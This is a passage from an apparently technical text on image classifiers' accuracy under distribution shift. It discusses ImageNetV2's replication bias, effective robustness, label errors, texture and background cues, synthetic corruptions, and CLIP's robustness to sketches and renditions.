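*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* is the most careful study in the table and has the smallest difference. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues set out to build a new test set that differed from the old one only by chance. They drew candidate images from Flickr, restricted to a similar period of upload dates, and reused the original labelling instructions and task layout. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Workers also judged a sample of the original ImageNet images, and the team picked ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, to match the original selection frequencies.

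Every model lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 points. To find out why, the team split the change in error into three parts. Write L_S and L_S′ for a model's error on the old and new test images, and L_D and L_D′ for its error on the whole distributions behind them. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

For ResNet-101 the left side is 23.8 − 35.7, or −11.9 points.

The last bracketed term is the random variation from which new images the team drew. With 10,000 images, it is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, so it can't account for the drop.

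The opening bracket, L_S − L_D, is the adaptivity gap. For almost ten years researchers had tried out models on the same test images and kept whatever scored well, which can produce models that suit those particular images. If this were the main cause, newer models should owe more of their lead to it and should lose more on fresh images. They lost slightly less. AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model in the study from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, a straight line fits well:

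new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

in percentage points. Each point gained on the old images was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that an adaptivity gap of equal size for every model would leave no trace in this line.

That leaves the middle bracket, the difference between the two distributions, which a further experiment supports. The team built two more test sets with higher selection frequencies from the same pool of Flickr candidates. On the set matched to ImageNet, which had an average selection frequency of 0.73, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. It fell by 3.2 points on a set averaging 0.85 and rose by 2.1 on the images that workers selected most often, which averaged 0.93. Although the team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, accuracy differed by 14 points between the first and last, about the same as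 the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and its equivalents.

Why should models as different as these fall along one line? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present as a possibility and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over the test set, its accuracy is

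Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies on two test sets makes their relationship linear, z₂ = uz₁ + v, where u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, u is 1 and every classifier's transformed accuracy falls by the same amount.

ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 64.3%, a drop of about 0.35 on the probit scale (from 0.71 to 0.37). The same drop would take AlexNet from 56.5% to about 43% and the best model from 82.9% to about 73%, close to the measured 44% and 72%. A single change in difficulty therefore roughly accounts for the losses of all three classifiers, despite their very different accuracies.

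### Effective robustness

A regular trend like this gives a better yardstick than raw accuracy. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented models. One falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but only because it was better to begin with, and it loses almost three times as much. They define the effective robustness of a classifier f as

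ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach.

For ImageNetV2, we can use the line fitted by Recht and colleagues to approximate β. It predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will get 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2, or 64.4%. ResNet-101 gets 64.3%, so its effective robustness is almost zero. CLIP gets 70.1%, nearly 6 points above the line. Taori and colleagues fit their own baseline after transforming each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which would give slightly different values for the prediction and effective robustness.

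"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" covered 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them standard ones that set the baseline. Accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). Most techniques meant to make models robust left accuracy on the shifted datasets about where the baseline predicted. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model gains beyond that prediction. Among accurate models, the highest figure quoted for shifts between datasets is 2.1 percentage points, for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. CLIP's result attracted attention because these earlier gains were so small.

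Effective robustness can mislead on its own, because a model can rise above the line by getting worse on the standard test. Taori and colleagues found this in networks trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels. On neighbouring frames of video, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but in the ResNet-50 family their accuracy on the shifted frames was 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version's. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the before-and-after difference in shifted accuracy.

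### Was the new test set a fair copy?

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that most of the ImageNetV2 drop comes from a flaw in the matching. It illustrates the flaw with two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the piles, keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand does, and it is still fair even though its record matches that of the trick coins.

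Selection frequencies measured with ten or so workers are noisy in the same way. ImageNet's images had already passed one round of filtering, while the Flickr candidates had not and were worse on average. If an image from each source has a measured frequency of 0.75, the Flickr image's value is more likely to be an overestimate. Matching the measured values therefore makes the new set's images less recognisable on average than ImageNet's. In a simple version of the argument, the true frequencies follow beta distributions, with parameters (α + 1, β) for ImageNet and (α, β) for Flickr. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the "matched" set is distributed like ImageNet and the rest like unfiltered Flickr. For α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set would be Flickr-like.

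The team then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the team's measurements, without further correction, cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Modeling the remaining noise statistically reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

This correction changes the explanation for the drop more than the drop itself. The classifiers lost about 12 points on correctly labelled photographs from the same website, and Recht and colleagues had already suspected that the new images were slightly harder. But we can no longer assume that a faithful copy of ImageNet would lower accuracy by 12 points. The correction also weakens the case against adaptivity, because the slope of the line falls to 1.01 ± 0.09, no longer clearly above 1. It affects CLIP's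 effective robustness less, because ResNet-101 and the models that set the baseline were tested on the same harder images, so the 64.4% that CLIP exceeded already reflects their difficulty.

Engstrom and colleagues could not determine where the last 3.6 points come from. They mention a change in what workers accept as one possible cause. Two groups of workers accepted ImageNet's photographs, one when the dataset was made and another years later, but the new photographs needed approval only from the later group. If the later group had a stricter or looser idea of what counts as a throne, for example, that difference would favour the old images.

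### Wrong labels and missing labels

A photograph labelled "banana" may also show an orange, which is another ImageNet class. If a classifier predicts "orange", the usual scoring counts it as wrong even though the picture contains one. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) rescored 315 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, accepting any valid label. With one label per image, the models scored 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. When any valid label counted, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and less than one point for 78 of the models. The researchers conclude that the drop is largely an artefact of scoring, because 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% in ImageNet.

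The 16% looks too low. It rests on the relabelling in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which sent only 24,889 of the 50,000 original images to human raters. The other images kept their one existing label, whatever else they showed, because every model used in that project had agreed with it. The ImageNetV2 labels come from a separate project. An earlier check by Shankar and colleagues, on 1,000 images from each set, found much closer shares of 30.0% and 34.4%. If ImageNetV2 has the more generous list of accepted answers, some of the shrinkage comes from the lists and not from the classifiers. Missing labels probably explain part of the drop, but it is still unclear how much.

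Plain labeling errors also matter. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (March 2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues reported results on new labels for 31,250 of ImageNet's original test images, from 625 classes. They left out most of the animals that only an expert can tell apart. They found more than one valid label on 37.9% of the images and none on 4.3%. The original label was not among the valid ones for about 14% of the images, including the 4.3% with no valid label.

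The new labels helped some models much more than others. EVA-02, the best ImageNet-trained classifier in the test, went from 90.1% to 90.0%, and two other supervised classifiers gained about one point each. Three versions of SigLIP, which learned from images and text as CLIP did, gained 3.0 to 4.0 points. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that reads text and images, gained 6.0 points and reached 82.4%. These figures count any answer as correct for images without a valid label. Kisel and colleagues observe that the more a model depends on ImageNet's training data, the less it benefits from the correction. A likely reason is that such models have learned ImageNet's labelling habits as well as its objects.

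This casts some doubt on the starting point of the banana comparison. ResNet-101 and CLIP both score 76.2% by the old labels, but CLIP may well recognise more of the images correctly. If its true lead on ImageNet were 3 points, the line would predict a score 3.3 points higher for it on ImageNetV2, and its effective robustness would shrink from 5.7 points to 2.4. Better labels for ImageNetV2 would probably raise CLIP's score there too, so the real figure could lie anywhere between the two or higher. The gaps of 35 points or more on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet are too large for an error of this size to matter.

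According to Taori and colleagues, Ali Borji pointed out possible problems with ObjectNet's labels but found that a substantial drop in accuracy remained after allowing for them.

### How well people do

The falling scores would be weaker evidence of a flaw in classifiers if people also found the new images hard. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best human labeller in the study by Shankar and colleagues scored 97.4% on ImageNet when any valid label counted, with 99.0% on objects and 95.4% on living things. By 2022 two models had passed that person overall, although not on objects. Classifiers score 12 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original by the usual scoring, but people score about as well on both.

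The lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured came from a different task, which may explain the apparent conflict with this result. Crowd workers skimmed grids of 48 pictures, and a worker in a hurry may skip a half-hidden banana that a careful labeller would name.

For ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues rely on a weaker argument. People reviewed these datasets and kept only correctly labelled images, so a perfect classifier should have no trouble with them. But a reviewer who confirms that a picture shows a banana already knows the proposed answer, and choosing the right one from 1,000 names is harder. Radford and colleagues saw how much this can matter when they asked five people to sort photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. The people averaged 54% without examples and 76% after one example of each breed, while zero-shot CLIP scored 93.5%. They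 could see the animals clearly but didn't know the breeds. Bananas are a good choice for the figure because anyone who knows the fruit can recognise it in a sketch without training.

### Is a sketch of a banana covariate shift?

Covariate shift requires that an image's correct label stay the same across datasets, but ImageNet's labelling rules complicate this for drawings. Recht and colleagues told their workers to avoid drawings and paintings, and state that ImageNet's instructions did the same. A worker who followed these instructions would not have selected a sketch of a banana for the label "banana".

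The instruction changed p_train(x) by making drawings rare, and it left p_train(y | x) undefined for most drawings. A refused image dropped out of the candidate pool instead of getting a different label, and ImageNet has no class for things that are not quite bananas. A classifier therefore can't learn from the training data that a sketched banana is something else, so the instruction doesn't make "banana" the wrong answer for a sketch or ImageNet Sketch a case of concept shift.

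Whether "banana" is the correct label for a sketch depends on the classifier's job. If the job is to name whatever a picture depicts, as in the upload app, the label is correct and the shift is covariate shift, with live images largely outside the training support. Some drawings probably got into ImageNet, since not all workers follow instructions. If the job is to find photographs of real fruit, a sketch has no correct label on the list, and ResNet-101's 25.2% measures performance on a task its training set ruled out. The toys in ImageNet-R raise the same question, because labellers can disagree about whether a plush banana is a banana or a toy.

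### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these datasets, often with a smaller version of CLIP. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy at 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.9% on ImageNetV2, 74.0% on ImageNet-R, 46.1% on ImageNet Sketch and 47.9% on ImageNet-A. Its average over the four shifted sets is 57.2%, 9.5 points below its ImageNet score. In the 2021 figures, ResNet-101 averages 32.5% on the same four sets, 43.7 points below its ImageNet score, and the large CLIP averages 74.1%, only 2.1 points below. Differences in the class lists affect all three averages, so the averages are better for comparing models than for judging how far any one model's accuracy falls.

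For CLIP models, the gap now depends heavily on the dataset. Both the small and large versions lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet Sketch, the small one loses 21 points and the large one 16. That dataset uses all 1,000 classes, so an easier class list doesn't reduce these losses. The large model loses nothing on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-101 got almost everything wrong. The gap seems to have changed less for classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Anzaku and colleagues found that they lose 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 11 to 14 in the 2019 study.

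Scores for models of this type also depend on the phrases used to represent the classes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* tests on ImageNet Sketch with "This is a sketch of a …" and on ImageNet-R with "This is an artistic rendering of …", so the phrases already describe the change in style. The upload app could use such phrases only if the style of each picture were known in advance.

The strongest general-purpose models are harder to compare across datasets. Kisel and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o because technical problems kept them from evaluating GPT-5 reliably, and they used only ImageNet's ordinary images. Their results show that such models trail the best specialised classifiers by less than the old labels suggested, but not how well they classify sketches or objects photographed from odd angles.

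### Datasets are not dates

The comparison illustrates what drift could do to a classifier, but it doesn't measure drift. No row of the table represents a later moment than another, so the fall in accuracy from top to bottom doesn't show a deployed classifier getting worse over time. Recht and colleagues took care to keep the passage of time from affecting their replication, since cars and mobile phones had changed a good deal after ImageNet's images were collected. The other datasets differ from ImageNet in style, setting or method of selection.

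To forecast accuracy from these scores, an operator would have to know how the mix of images changes. Suppose the upload app used ResNet-101, and its photographs were as hard to classify as ImageNet's and its drawings as hard as ImageNet Sketch's. When the primary schools join and drawings rise from 2% to 16.5% of uploads, the app's accuracy would fall from 75.2% to 67.8%. With CLIP, it would fall from 75.9% to 73.6%.

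## Experiments that change one property of the image

A sketch differs from a photograph in colour, texture, background and line, so ResNet-101's low score on ImageNet Sketch doesn't show which of these differences is responsible. To find out, researchers take images that a classifier classifies correctly, change one property while keeping the object and its label the same, and classify them again. If nothing else differs between the two versions, the change must have caused any difference in the predictions. Changing only one property is hard, and most disputes about these experiments concern something else that changed with it.

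### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best-known image of this kind is a cat with elephant skin. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, scan an image with small filters and combine the results layer by layer. The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as fur, in 16 broad categories. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, then used a style-transfer program to repaint the objects with the textures. Participants saw each result for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

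Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but that result was harder to interpret, since a network trained on photographs may fail on line drawings simply because it wasn't trained on any.

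Networks can come to rely on texture because it is often enough to classify ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. The correct class was among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. After training on these images, the patch network had a top-five accuracy of 10.0% on repainted test images. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of its cue-conflict answers, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images, so the preference for texture came from the training images, not the architecture.

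This may explain the banana sketches. A pencil drawing keeps the banana's outline but loses the texture of its skin, so a classifier that depends on that texture has little information left to identify it. This is an interpretation, because banana was not among the 16 categories and a sketch usually lacks colour and background too.

### Whether the texture finding still holds

Later work has found several flaws in the cue-conflict experiments. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer also covers the background with the new texture, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape. The added texture also brings colour and fragments of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic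 Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the models' shape scores, although the shapes were the same.

The usual shape score also leaves out every answer that names neither the shape nor the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from their full list of labels. On average, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers were neither. People had trouble with the images as well. Participants' agreement when naming the textures was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

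Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs, weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, and recorded how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserved edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task.

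| Share of original accuracy kept (%) | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. But their manipulations were not equally strong. By their own measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. If the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape, the basic ResNet-50 might have lost much more than a fifth of its accuracy. Comparing classifiers within a column is safer because they all faced the same change. In every column,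 the basic ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy of the four, and CLIP came close to the human result.

Kim and colleagues built a test from images that carry only one cue, either shape or texture. Ten of its classes are recognisable by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. For each image, they take the rank r of the correct label in the model's full list of answers, then average 1/r over all images with the same cue. The texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of the two averages. For an ordinary ResNet-50 it is 0.49, almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP, an openly available family of CLIP-style models, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, both prefer shape. The result depends partly on the choice of classes, since ten other textures could have been easier or harder to recognise.

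Blurring the old images can change even a single model's score a great deal. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report that a large OpenCLIP model chose the shape in 60% of its counted answers. Blurring the test images steadily raised that share without any retraining, because blur removes fine texture and leaves the large outlines. The researchers used this to explain why Imagen, an image generator that others had turned into a classifier and that first shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, had reached 99%.

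Studies from later in 2026 disagree, partly because they test different abilities. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard image models mostly follow texture on cue-conflict images made from a small version of ImageNet, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. Randomising the textures did not affect how well several of these networks separated an object from its background, a task that requires finding the object's shape but not naming it.

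General-purpose models that read both images and text can do badly when only an object's outline remains. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 such models on white silhouettes against a black background. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 84.6% to 17.1% on 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers call this a "texture bias cliff", but missing texture may not explain the whole drop, because the silhouettes also lacked colour, background and every line inside the outline, and were at most 200 pixels across. The loss was much smaller on a set of thin objects, where 16 open-weight models averaged 47.5% with the full picture and 46.5% with the silhouette. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the wording of a prompt could push some models of this type towards answering by shape or by texture.

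The evidence suggests that an ImageNet-trained ResNet with basic training depends on small local details far more than people or CLIP do. It does not support the broader claim that CNNs are texture-biased by nature. Missing skin texture is therefore a less complete explanation for the banana sketch than it seemed in 2018, because a drawing keeps short stretches of outline, which are local shape. However, a pencil line doesn't look much like the edge between a yellow fruit and a table.

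### Backgrounds

A classifier can also learn which backgrounds objects usually appear against. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measures this by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The new background comes from a picture of the same class in one version and of a random class in the other. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the effect of those traces should largely cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. The difference, called the background gap, is the accuracy a classifier loses when the background stops matching the object. The models in the study often gave wrong answers because of a mismatched background, and they could also classify pictures without the object.

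In 2018, Beery and colleagues studied a related weakness using photographs of wild animals taken in places absent from the training data. The photographs were unedited, so light, vegetation and camera position changed along with the place.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied how much an object mismatched its scene. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes to get 1,137 empty scenes, and inserted objects from 918 classes. They measured the mismatch using the last layer of each of ten trained classifiers, which holds one vector for each class. The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, rescaled and then averaged over the ten classifiers. By this measure, a hen is close to other birds and far from a television.

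All 35 models in the study, including CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest pairings and the most distant. The trend remained after Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and position. The curves looked quite different when they measured distance by WordNet or by CLIP's text vectors, so the steady decline applies to distance as image classifiers represent it and may not hold for every way a scene can be unusual.

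When shown scenes with the object removed, six representative models still named the object correctly in 13.3% of them on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one, roughly nine times the share expected by chance. The models were 12 to 16 points less accurate on objects against plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than on the original photographs. The object was still the main cue, but the models did better when the background matched it.

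Some of the errors arose late in the model's processing. In one vision transformer, many patches still indicated the correct object when the final answer was wrong. Re-ranking the answers by what the patches indicated raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method.

Unfamiliar backgrounds may partly explain why ResNet-101 does so badly on ObjectNet. If most bananas in the training images lie in fruit bowls or on market stalls, a kitchen floor removes some of the evidence for "banana" and may add evidence for something else. This is also an interpretation, and the study by Bersch and colleagues gives a reason to be careful with it. Nature scenes caused most of the interference in that study, while settings connected with people, a group that includes kitchens, sometimes made an unrelated object easier to recognise.

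### Computed blur, noise and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C in 2019 by applying 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption to ImageNet's test images, each at five strengths. The corruptions include random noise, several kinds of blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. The main score is the corruption error, which is 100 for AlexNet and lower for better models. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet images, the score fell to 69.3. The network improved strongly on 13 of the 15 kinds of corruption, although it had not trained on any of them. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to relying on shape, but repainting also makes the training images more varied, which could help on its own.

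ImageNet-C may not be a shift for a model trained on images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. Accuracy on ImageNet-C therefore can't show whether such a model can handle unfamiliar distortions or was simply trained on similar ones. The researchers designed six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, one that pastes small image patches over it, and one that cuts it into bent vertical lines.

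A large vision transformer, trained CLIP-style on two billion web images and then on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of undistorted pictures correctly in a 16-category task. Averaged over five distortion strengths, its accuracy was 88.2% when squares of the image alternated between light and dark, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on pictures covered with patches. Training on the same distortions raised accuracy on the patched pictures to 67.4%, so they still contained enough information to do better.

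Li and colleagues also tested 19 people. The best models did much better than the best person on three of the six distortions, including the pasted patches, and about as well on the other three. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten every model on damaged images. The current models still make different mistakes from people, and the researchers suspect that the models use cues such as leftover background pixels. A high score on damaged images therefore doesn't mean that a model recognises an object the way a person does.

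### Real light and real camera settings

A real camera can lose detail before it saves an image, while computed blur is added afterward. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES to test changes that occur before the image is saved. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on or off. They also varied the camera's sensitivity to light (ISO), its shutter speed and the width of its lens opening.

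For 1,000 of the photographs, the researchers used four values of each of the three settings, or 64 combinations. For the other 1,000, they used three values of each, or 27 combinations. They also took five shots of every photograph on automatic under each of the two lighting conditions. This gives 1,000 × 2 × (64 + 5) + 1,000 × 2 × (27 + 5) = 202,000 images.

Training on the usual computed distortions did not prepare models for the real changes in light and camera settings in ImageNet-ES. Adding such real changes to the training data made a model more robust on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. Choosing better camera settings also helped, enough for a small network to perform about as well as much larger ones. The best settings for the classifier were not always those that looked best to people, so a camera's automatic mode, which is designed to take pictures that look good to people, may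 not give a classifier the most useful picture.

Because the camera photographed a screen, ImageNet-ES measures the effects of exposure and camera noise better than those of lighting on real objects. Turning on a ceiling lamp can wash out a displayed banana, but it can't make the banana cast a shadow on the table or bring out the curve of its skin.

### Whether synthetic results carry over to natural shifts

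Doing well on these tests is only weakly related to doing well on the natural datasets, which suggests that the tests miss much of what goes wrong in new photographs. Taori and colleagues ran their 204 models under 213 test conditions and compared robustness to computed damage with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet score predicts. Among models that had special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24, so one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For resistance to tiny pixel changes designed to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. They reached similar conclusions with other natural datasets.

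Part of the weakness may be statistical. Very few accurate models had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and such small differences are hard to predict. Averaging over many kinds of damage can also hide a useful one. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened or blurred images tracked the natural datasets better than most other tests did. But models trained on such images gained little on the natural datasets, so the correlation didn't lead to a remedy.

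Synthetic training can help a classifier recognize renditions, such as paintings and toys, even when it does almost nothing for ordinary objects in new photographs. On ImageNet-R, a model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort and recombine images, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. This makes sense if the methods disturb texture, because renditions differ in texture from the training photographs much more than new photographs do.

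In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture. With the ResNet-101 architecture, CLIP scored 30 points higher on ImageNet-R and 16 points higher on ImageNet Sketch. This advantage did not extend to synthetic changes and deliberate attacks, on which the CLIP models averaged 11.8 points below their counterparts.

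The CLIP models with that deficit are smaller than the one in the banana comparison. On ordinary ImageNet images, the four that had counterparts already trailed them by an average of 15.7 points. We would expect a less accurate model to score lower on damaged images too, and Wang and colleagues find that the two groups have comparable effective robustness outside the natural datasets. CLIP's special advantage disappears there, but the averages don't show that damage hurts CLIP more than it hurts other classifiers.

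Words in an image can cause CLIP to misclassify it. When Wang and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet picture, the ResNet-101 version of CLIP classified 25.3% of the pictures correctly, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary ResNet-101. CLIP learned from text as well as pictures, and it responds to words inside an image. A user of the upload app could cause a milder version of this problem by photographing a banana next to a cereal box.

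Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP's lead on natural datasets comes partly from training on similar pictures. They removed test images that closely resembled pictures in a public collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on repainted ImageNet images. This fits their suspicion, but photographs with many near-matches online are probably typical views of their objects, which are easier for any classifier.

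### From the effect of a change to the effect of drift

A controlled change can show that a particular classifier uses a cue and how much accuracy it loses without it. As with the dataset scores, forecasting drift also requires knowing how the mix of images will change. Suppose that moving an object from a closely related background to an unrelated one lowers the upload app's accuracy by 14 points, the middle of the range that Bersch and colleagues found. Overall accuracy then falls by 2.8 points if a fifth of uploads change in this way over a year, but by only 0.14 points if one in a hundred does.

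Real changes also come in combinations. A banana photographed on a kitchen floor at night may have an unfamiliar background, sensor noise and motion blur. If each alone lowers accuracy by 5 points, the three together might lower it by 15, or by much more if the classifier used one cue to make up for the loss of another. ImageNet-ES can show such interactions among its camera settings because it includes every combination of the values tested, but most other experiments change one thing at a time.

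These experiments also hold the label fixed and usually keep the mix of classes constant, so they test covariate shift by design. Blurring or repainting images will not show how accuracy would change if the app's operator reclassified plantains or if bananas became more popular.

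## Experiments that change the training data

Editing an image can show which cues a classifier uses, but not how it came to use them. ResNet-101 and CLIP are equally accurate on ImageNet's photographs, yet CLIP scores 35 points higher on sketches. Their training differs in almost every way. CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels, and from about 300 times as many images, collected from all over the web. Its developers never fitted it to ImageNet, and it had probably also trained on many drawings. To find out which of these differences explain the gap, researchers change one part of the training and test the resulting model on the same datasets.

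### Fitting CLIP to ImageNet

CLIP's developers ran an early experiment of this kind. They left CLIP's image network unchanged and fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet's training images, which scored each class by a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's image vector. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, from 76.2% to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field roughly three years. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, the close copy of ImageNet. But it fell on the datasets that differ more from ImageNet, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

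Fitting a new classifier to ImageNet removed most of CLIP's effective robustness. For a model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts 74.6% on ImageNetV2. The new classifier reached 75.9%, which is 1.3 points above the line, compared with 5.7 for zero-shot CLIP. CLIP's developers also fitted classifiers to smaller numbers of ImageNet images, from 1 to 128 per class, and effective robustness shrank as the number grew. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted datasets.

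A plausible explanation is that the linear classifier gives weight to anything that separates the classes in ImageNet's photographs, including typical backgrounds and other shortcuts. The developers raised this possibility but could not confidently explain the result.

CLIP's success with drawings has little to do with its never having been fitted to ImageNet. Fitting it to ImageNet lowered its accuracy on sketches by less than three points, to 57.4%, compared with 25.2% for ResNet-101. Some of that gap reflects CLIP's higher ImageNet accuracy, since better ImageNet models usually do better on sketches too. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned whole CLIP image networks on ImageNet. Robustness fell but remained substantial in networks from almost every original training set. CLIP must have acquired most of its ability to recognise sketches in its original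 training.

### More images of the same kind

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of training set size by training networks on subsets of ImageNet, ranging from a half to 1/32 of the full dataset. Accuracy fell on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 together, along the usual line, so effective robustness did not change. It also did not change when they cut the number of classes to 500, 250 or 125. However, all of these training sets were smaller than ImageNet, and they allow that size might matter only beyond some point.

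The results for models trained on larger collections are uneven. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on shifts between datasets. A network that used 300 million images from a private Google collection had 1.1 points, but another trained on the same collection had −0.23. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, where the best model with extra training data reached 29.1 points.

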